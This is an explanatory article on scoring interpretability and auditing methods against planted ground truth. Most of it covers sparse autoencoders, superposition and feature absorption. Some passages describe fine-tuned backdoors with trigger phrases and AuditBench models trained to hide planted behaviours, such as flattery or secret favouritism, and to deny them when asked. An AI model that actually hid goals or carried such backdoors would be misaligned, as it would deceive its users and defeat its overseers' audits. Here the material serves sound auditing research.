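# Planted ground truth: scoring safety and interpretability methods on models whose answer is known

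## What is planted ground truth, and why is it needed?

Planted ground truth is a way of testing methods used mainly in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and compute, and auditing, the search for unintended behaviour in AI systems. The experimenter puts a known structure into a network, or into the data it learns from, then runs the method and measures how much of the structure the method recovers. The structure is the "ground truth", the correct answer used to score the method's output, and it is "planted" because the experimenter put it there on purpose.

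Planted ground truth is needed because of how neural networks are made. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from earlier units, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The weights are set by training rather than by hand, with small adjustments until the outputs fit the training examples. So developers can read every weight in a finished network and still not know which algorithm it runs.

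An interpretability method describes the algorithm a network uses, for example by claiming that one component detects French text or that six others carry out addition. The description may be convincing, but for an ordinary network there is no known correct answer to check it against. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists some of the consequences. Researchers report hand-picked examples, leave out comparisons with simple alternatives, and reward explanations for being persuasive rather than for matching the mechanism.

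### What the methods look for

When a network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, its activation. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in that space, with activations lying further along it when the property is more strongly present.

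A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works fairly well when few features are present at once, but it means that a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to undo superposition. It learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction matches one feature. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a given task, and many researchers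 work on finding circuits automatically.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains a certain phrase. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can study the behaviour or the methods for finding it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are common model organisms.

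### Many accounts can fit one network

There is direct evidence that plausibility is a poor guide. *Position (2026)*, which argues for studying how networks change during training, cites work in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (heat maps of the parts of an input that most affect the output) gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Those networks had not learned anything yet, so the interpretations could not have reflected a learned algorithm, though they may have reflected structure in the data.

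Several different explanations of the same network can pass even tests that are stricter than plausibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these allowed an average of 535.8 different readings of its units as logic gates, all consistent with the activations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to swapped-in values as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements with a perfect score, 159 in total. When they repeated the experiment with other starting weights and network sizes, no network had exactly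 one circuit interpretation.

These are toy networks, and the team found fewer explanations when it trained a network on several logic gates at once, so larger models might be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so has to show it. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough. That seems a fair defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but it helps an auditor much less, because an auditor asking whether a model has a hidden goal cannot accept two incompatible answers.

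Careful work on real examples has the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, which are abstract operations related to ordinary arithmetic. In 2023, one team published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, another team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete.

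### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and one of the best-known warnings about it came from their field. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Jonas explained the choice of chip in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*: "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

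An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and rebuilt the wiring of its 3,510 transistors in a simulator accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and break any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a brain. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

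They began by disabling transistors one at a time, as one might study brain damage, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of 200 others stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 implement simple functions such as adding bits, and the pattern of failures would be unlikely to carry over to another game. A researcher without the circuit diagram, however, might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

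Other analyses were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists would often call a cell that did this "tuned" to brightness, yet none of the five examples shown had any direct connection to pixel brightness. Averaged activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Clustering the wiring diagram produced several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one.

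Some methods were partly successful. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

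Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, that their simulated games only got as far as booting, and that the damage experiments would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They judged the analyses by their own sense of what a satisfying understanding would look like, without scoring them. Still, the results resembled published findings about brains, and only knowledge of the chip's design revealed their shortcomings. Jonas and Kording called the chip a "model organism" and recommended testing methods on artificial systems like it before trusting them on brains.

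Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) have since brought the idea to explanations of AI in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. Many such explanations rely on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The original chip has no gradients because its signals are all-or-nothing, so the team rebuilt the console as a program that supplies them and exactly matches a reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games. In Space Invaders the joystick moves a cannon, but the plain gradient from joystick to screen is zero everywhere, so a heat map of it would show that the joystick has no effect. After the team corrected how the program handles the cannon's position, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon. The console can be used to test explanation methods, but Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any on it.

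### What researchers plant

Engineers designed the chip, so how it worked was already known. A trained network has no such known answer, so an experimenter has to plant one. In current practice, the planted answer is a set of features in the data, an algorithm in a network, or a behaviour or objective in a trained model.

To plant features, the experimenter writes the program that generates the data. The program might define 100 features, give each a direction in a space of only 20 dimensions, and build each data point by adding up the few features present in it. The experimenter then trains a sparse autoencoder on only these sums and checks whether its learned directions match the original 100. The toy model of superposition is similar: it is a small network that must represent many features in few dimensions.

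An experimenter plants an algorithm by making a network carry out known steps in known places. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such networks in *InterpBench*. One completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to", where the right next word is "Alice". Its planted circuit finds the name that occurs twice, marks it for suppression and raises the probability of the other names. A method for finding circuits should return only the components that carry out these steps, and all of them.

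Researchers usually plant behaviours in full-sized language models by fine-tuning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. The test is whether an investigator can name the behaviour. The same design works for audits of models with a planted hidden objective.

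### The parts of a planted test

A sound test needs a planted object, a check that the network actually contains it, a method that uses no prior knowledge of it, a metric, and a baseline.

The check matters because planting can fail without anyone noticing. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods (2026)* distinguishes the properties that generated the correct labels from the properties that drive a model's predictions. A network can produce the correct labels by relying on something other than the planted property. A method that reports the planted property is then wrong about the network, and a method that misses it may be right.

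Gupta and colleagues checked that the planted algorithm was installed by running a network on one input, replacing some of its internal activations with those from another input, and requiring the output to change as the algorithm predicts. They also swapped activations outside the planted circuit and required the output to stay the same. They trained the network until both requirements held in 100% of validation cases. Without the second requirement, every planted part can behave correctly while other parts also help produce the output, which makes the supposed ground truth incomplete. The check is simpler for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and confirmed that the behaviour appeared more often than in the original model before fine-tuning.

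A test is blind if neither the method nor the person adjusting it can use the answer. In *AuditBench*, the investigator is a language model that knows some behaviour has been planted but not which. Less obviously, a researcher can leak the answers into a tool by adjusting it until it works on the test models. *AuditBench* therefore sets aside 12 of its 56 models for tool development.

A metric turns the method's output into a number, and its details affect how hard the test is. The *AuditBench* investigator makes ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted answer. This rule is lenient, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor's single best guess would be right.

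The baseline is the score that a simple method gets on the same test. When the investigator could only chat with the model, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it also had a tool that pushes the model's activations in the direction of honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%. A tool that reads a model's internals may look effective even when asking the model would have revealed the same information. *Pando (2026)*, a benchmark whose models follow a planted decision tree, therefore counts only the improvement over methods that use inputs and outputs alone.

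### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Four measures recur throughout this research. Suppose a network has ten components, four of which belong to the planted circuit, and a method scores each component by how likely it is to belong. When all ten are ranked from highest score to lowest, the planted components come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. The experimenter still has to decide how many of the top-ranked components to count as the method's answer.

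| Components in the answer | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| All 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of the answer that is correct, and recall is the share of the planted components that the answer contains. Adding components to an answer never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. The answer in the bottom row includes every component, which takes no skill, and still gets an F1 of 0.57, so an F1 means little unless one knows what a trivial answer would score.

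AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it is the same for every row of the table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 4 planted components with each of the 6 others gives 24 pairs. The planted component ranks higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when true cases are rare, as they often are in searches for backdoors. If 10 prompts out of 10,000 contain a trigger, and a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, its AUROC would usually be above 0.9. But the detector would also raise about 500 false alarms, so its precision would be less than 2%.

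## How are features planted in synthetic data, and how is their recovery scored?

Researchers plant features either by training a small network to compress them or by generating activations directly from a list of known features. The second method needs no network and gives researchers as much test data as they want.

### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the standard example of a small network with planted features. Its input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. With S at 0.95, for example, each feature is present in one input in twenty. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild the original list.

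To squeeze the list x, the network multiplies it by a grid of weights W with m rows and n columns, which gives h = Wx. Column i of the grid, Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. To rebuild the list, the network uses the same weights again. It measures how far h lies along each feature's direction, adds a constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is the ReLU, and the full output is

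x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the weighted squared error, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², over many inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it sets how much an error on that feature counts toward the total.

If a column of W in the trained network has a length close to 0, the network has dropped the corresponding feature, and if the length is close to 1, the network has stored it. The angles between the columns show which features overlap.

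Elhage and colleagues first gave the network 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, each in its own dimension, no matter how rarely the features appeared. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but it stored more than five as the features became rarer. It first put the less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the most important features kept their own dimensions the longest.

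The reason is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can give the first feature the direction +1 and the second −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel.

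Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error for features that are either 0 or 1, each present with probability p. Storing two features in opposite directions gives an average error of 2p², while storing one and dropping the other gives an error of p. If p is 5%, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05.

The comparison also depends on the importance of each feature, I₁ and I₂. Dropping the second feature adds I₂p to the loss, and overlapping the two adds (I₁ + I₂)p², so overlapping gives a lower loss when p is below I₂ ÷ (I₁ + I₂). For two equally important features, this limit is one half. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and above that dropping the second feature gives a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance.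 They found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. The second feature was dropped, overlapped with the first, or took the dimension for itself.

None of this works without the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the opposite pair recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. Probes are usually linear, so a low probe score does not prove that a feature is absent.

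Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with value t, the network computes t for that feature and −t/2 for the other two, and the ReLU sets both negative values to zero. If all three are present with the same value, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

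Elhage and colleagues measured how much space each feature gets with a fraction they called its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's column. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including feature i itself, lies along feature i's direction, Ŵᵢ (Wᵢ scaled to length 1). A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature in a triangle scores 2/3. When the team trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The team suspected that this regular geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

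### Features in the data but not in the network

Planting features in synthetic data can fail because a network may not store all of them. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 features, about 50 of which were present at a time. Although all the features were equally common and important, narrow networks stored only some of them and represented the rest with vectors of almost zero length. The number of stored features rose with network width until every feature had a direction.

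The width needed for this is roughly proportional to the number of features present at once times a slowly changing logarithm. When some features are more common than others, the network stores those first. In the toy model, a researcher can check W to see which features the network never stored and leave them out of the scoring, but a language model has nothing equivalent to check.

The basic toy model also treats features as independent, which real ones rarely are. Elhage and colleagues linked some features so that they always appeared together. The network tended to keep these features perpendicular or side by side, and when dimensions were very scarce it merged two of them into one direction halfway between. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used words from internet text as features and found that overlap between words that occur together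 can help the network rebuild its input, whereas in the basic model overlap is only noise to filter out. The toy model is still convenient for testing methods, including those that split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

### Generating activations without a network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations to train on, and a program can generate those without a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large-scale generator of such activations and a standard set of planted features.

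The generator first gives each feature a direction by drawing one random number per dimension from a bell curve and scaling the resulting list to length 1. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen this way are usually close to perpendicular. A short optimisation then pushes the directions slightly further apart.

For each activation, the generator chooses which features are active, or "fire". It draws one number per feature from a standard bell curve and counts the feature as firing if the number is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how often the feature should fire. For a firing rate of 0.01 it is 2.326, because 1% of draws exceed that value. If two such features were independent, both would fire in one activation out of 10,000. When the generator correlates their numbers, they fire together more often (or less often, if the correlation is negative), while each still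 fires 1% of the time.

The generator correlates features by drawing 25 shared random numbers for each activation and mixing them, in different proportions, into every feature's own random number. Features with similar mixtures tend to fire together. This avoids storing a separate correlation for each pair of 16,384 features, which would take a table of about 268 million entries.

The generator then draws a strength for each firing feature from another bell curve, cut off at zero. In the standard configuration the average strength runs from 5 for the most common feature down to 4 for the rarest.

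The generator can also make some features children of others. If "retriever" is a child of "dog", the generator sets "retriever" to zero whenever "dog" is not firing. It can make children of the same parent, such as "retriever" and "poodle", mutually exclusive. When several of them would fire, it picks one at random and switches off the others. A child's strength can also rise and fall with its parent's.

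These rules would make children rarer than intended. If "dog" should fire in 10% of activations and "retriever" in 2%, drawing them independently at those rates and then removing every retriever without a dog would leave "retriever" in only 0.2% of activations. The generator therefore draws "retriever" at a rate of 20%, which the removal reduces to 2%. A similar but approximate correction makes up for mutual exclusion.

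Finally, the generator multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a small constant vector.

The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and siblings are mutually exclusive. The other 5,504 features have no parents or children. Initial firing rates range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest, and an average of 34 features fire at once.

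Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding with the absolute value of the cosine between feature directions, which is 1 for identical or opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between a feature and its closest neighbour, it averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

All of the planted features are certain to be in the activations because the generator put them there, unlike the features in the toy model. The drawback is that the generator gives them random directions, while a trained network arranges its features partly according to which ones occur together. The generator also assumes that every feature is a direction, which may be false for some concepts in language models.

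Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, and no SAE design they tested meets it perfectly. An SAE that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better on a real model. Success on the benchmark would be weaker evidence about real models, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or what else the generator leaves out.

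### How to score what comes back

An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each latent (hidden unit) fires, and its decoder gives each latent the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use several measures to compare these latents with the planted features.

**Explained variance** is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the total variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. This measure does not use the planted features, so researchers can calculate it for any language model. The remaining measures need a known answer.

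**MCC** (mean correlation coefficient) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the planted features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature to maximize the total cosine, again ignoring the sign, and MCC is the average cosine of the pairs. It is unrelated to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which has the same abbreviation.

**Uniqueness** shows whether several latents duplicate the same feature. Each latent's match is the planted feature with the closest direction, and uniqueness is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. If ten latents match only seven different features, uniqueness is 0.7.

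**F1 per latent** measures how well each latent detects its closest feature. It calculates precision, recall and F1 over many activations, counting a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

The right baseline for MCC is above zero. In the standard configuration, a random direction has a cosine of roughly 0.15 with the nearest planted feature, so an SAE with random directions would score near 0.15.

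An SAE can score perfectly on feature recovery without reconstructing its input perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an ideal SAE of this size by copying in the directions and exact activations of the first 4,096 planted features. It scores 1 on both MCC and F1, but its reconstruction cannot be perfect because it leaves out the other 12,288 features. Because training rewards reconstruction, it may favour a different SAE from the one that recovers the features best.

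### Feature absorption

Even an SAE with enough latents for every feature can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering the features. Suppose the planted features are "dog", with strength 1, and its child "retriever", with strength 1.5, and their directions are perpendicular. A quarter of dogs are retrievers. A dog that isn't a retriever produces the activation (1, 0), where the first number is the dog component, and a retriever produces (1, 1.5).

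The obvious solution has one latent for each feature. An ordinary dog activates one latent and a retriever activates both, so a dog activates 1.25 latents on average.

In another solution, one latent activates only for dogs that are not retrievers, and the other points along the sum of the dog and retriever parts, (1, 1.5). A retriever then activates only the second latent, which also supplies the "dog" part. An ordinary encoder can do this by calculating the first latent as the dog part minus two-thirds of the retriever part, which is 1 for a dog that is not a retriever and 1 − 1 = 0 for a retriever.

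| | One latent per feature | "Dog" folded into "retriever" |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents per dog | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Total activation per dog | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.916 |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 1 |
| Recall for "dog" | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average F1 | 1 | 0.93 |

The MCC is calculated from the latents' directions. The first latent still points along "dog", so its cosine is 1. The second has length √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.803, so its cosine with "retriever" is 1.5 ÷ 1.803 = 0.832. The MCC is the average of the two, 0.916. Recall for "dog" is 0.75 because the dog latent does not fire for the quarter of dogs that are retrievers.

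SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises either the number of active latents or their total activation. The second solution reconstructs just as well with fewer active latents and lower total activation, so training favours it even though it is wrong. A researcher studying a real language model could calculate only the first three rows of the table, and on those rows the second SAE would look better.

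Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. A latent appears to track a general feature but does not fire in some cases, because a more specific latent has absorbed the general feature's direction and fires instead. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. With everything else unchanged, they then made the second feature fire only when the first did. The latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second pointed along the sum of both. The other two features were unaffected.

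They also proved that absorption lowers the training penalty. Suppose a parent and a child both have strength 1, and the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction. When both are present, the parent's latent needs to fire at only 1 − δ, because the child's latent supplies the rest. The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, while the total activation falls from 2 to 2 − δ. A penalty on total activation therefore pushes δ towards 1. In the proof, the child latent's direction can grow longer as it takes in more of the parent. If its length is fixed at 1, as in the dog example, absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

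Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary, the parent's latent still fired when the child was present, but only at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. It stopped firing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Since F1 counts any activation above zero as firing, it would not reflect the drop to 0.22.

An SAE with too few latents fails in a different way. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this with a single latent for a parent feature and its child, where the child was present in a fifth of the parent's appearances. The latent learned a mixture of the two, with about a quarter as much weight on the child as on the parent, so its cosine with the parent was about 0.97. It still fired at the right times because the child never appeared alone. Hedging of this kind therefore lowers MCC slightly and leaves F1 unchanged, whereas full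 absorption lowers both.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for another problem, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents of several children. Suppose k children are active, each made up of the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the children add λk in total. A single parent latent adds λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k ÷ (k − 1). The SAE then loses the differences between the children, so explained variance falls, which does not happen in the dog example.

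Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", and a latent for that specific word fired instead. The team had no planted answer, so they used a probe trained to recognise first letters. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it had little effect if they first removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the information that the word starts with S.

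Real cases of absorption may not form a simple hierarchy like dogs and retrievers, where one concept contains the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and finds that none lies inside its parent latent. Nearly all the pairs look more like two overlapping concepts. Absorption itself could explain part of this, since a dog latent that has stopped firing on retrievers no longer contains them.

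## What have planted features shown about sparse autoencoders?

Tests with planted features have shown that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct activations well while recovering few of the features in them. They have also shown that some of the scores researchers use to compare SAEs on real language models do not track how well the SAEs recover features.

Most of these tests compare several types of SAE, which differ in how they choose or train their latents:

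- A standard SAE has a penalty on total activation in its training loss.
- TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and the latent stays off below it.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents. The first 128 might have to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on. This pushes general features into the early latents and reduces absorption.
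- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time. After each pick, it subtracts that latent's contribution and looks for the latent that best fits the remainder.

Researchers call the average number of active latents per input L0.

### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features had random directions and fired independently, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the planted data. The team measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent.

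In the first test, every feature fired in 0.625% of activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

In the second test, the firing rates had a long tail, from about 6% down to about 0.0003%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a feature that fires three times in a million activations adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to recover it.

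A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because it has 3,200 latents for only 100 dimensions. Even if the latents point in random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.33 with it, and so accounts for about 11% of its squared length. Each further latent can account for part of what remains, so twenty well-chosen latents can rebuild most of the activation without matching any feature.

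Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap on *SynthSAEBench*. They trained every SAE type listed above except plain TopK, with 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both MCC (the average cosine similarity between matched latents and features) and F1, although their reconstruction was poor.

Even so, the F1 of the Matryoshka SAEs peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because one is averaged over latents and the other over features. But the probes show that a simple linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not find such a readout.

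Matching Pursuit showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor recovery of the planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. Explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell, but dropped for every other type of autoencoder. With fewer dimensions, some latent is always close to the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, so a method that searches for the best fit at every step can improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

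### Why training favours the wrong latents

The reconstruction error itself causes feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents blends correlated features. Suppose a parent feature fires alone in 30% of activations and together with its child in another 10%, always with strength 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. A single latent that points along the parent misses the child, so the average squared error is 0.10. If the latent tilts towards the child until its cosine with the parent is 0.96, the error on the parent alone rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error when both fire drops from 1 to about 0.45. The average falls to 0.07, so minimizing the error during training tilts the latent.

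Features that tend not to occur together also cause hedging. An SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and this vector can supply the average amount of a feature that has no latent. If that feature is rarer than usual when another one fires, the other feature's latent learns to subtract some of it. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between some positively correlated features, but it did not help with negatively correlated ones in the *Feature Hedging* experiments.

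Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. The nested groups in a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption, but each inner group hedges because it is in effect a narrow SAE. In a planted example with one parent feature and three child features, giving the inner group a quarter of the usual weight made hedging and absorption roughly cancel.

*Feature Hedging* also found evidence of hedging in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. It added 64 latents to SAEs for the model, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. An old latent that had been hedging should give up its share of a feature once a new latent takes over that feature. The old latents moved more than chance would predict at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, but much less in the wide SAEs. In one case, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that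 lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

A wrong L0 causes the same kind of blending even when there are enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

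The reason is again reconstruction error. An SAE limited to 5 active latents cannot represent 11 features separately, but a latent that mixes in correlated features can cover part of the missing ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and its latents still became mixtures of features.

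This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lower error. When L0 is too low, a perfect SAE would have higher error than a wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the latents overlap least, which was the true value in their planted data. On Gemma 2 2B, probes that use only a few latents also performed best at this L0. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

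Neither problem explains the failures in the 100-dimensional test, because the features in that test were independent and the width and L0 were both correct. BatchTopK recovered 50 perpendicular features exactly but almost none of 3,200 crowded ones, so crowding is the most likely cause. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

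### Why the two studies rank SAEs differently

Matryoshka SAEs did best on *SynthSAEBench* but were among the failures in the 100-dimensional test. The two studies differ in many ways.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents per planted feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cosine with the nearest other feature | about 0.37 | about 0.15 |
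| Active features per 100 dimensions | 20 | about 4 |
| Firing rates | all 0.625%, or 0.0003% to 6% | 0.05% to 40% |
| Correlation and hierarchy | no | yes |
| Recovery averaged over | features | latents |

The data alone cannot explain the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types of autoencoder on *SynthSAEBench* and averaged the cosine between planted features and their closest latents. At an L0 of 100, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. TopK therefore kept its lead on data with correlated and hierarchical features. The other study did not include TopK, so this lead does not conflict with its results, but Matryoshka's last place does.

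Width is a plausible explanation. If the average covers all 16,384 features, even an ideal SAE with 4,096 latents would score only about 0.35, because three-quarters of the features would have no latent. The score of 0.825 in Korznikov and colleagues' work therefore suggests that they used many more latents, although they do not report the number. In a narrow SAE, every type has to hedge, so Matryoshka may gain more from reducing absorption than it loses from hedging. In a wide SAE, the other types have enough latents to avoid most hedging, but Matryoshka's inner groups still hedge. This would fit both results, but confirming it would take an experiment that changed only the width.

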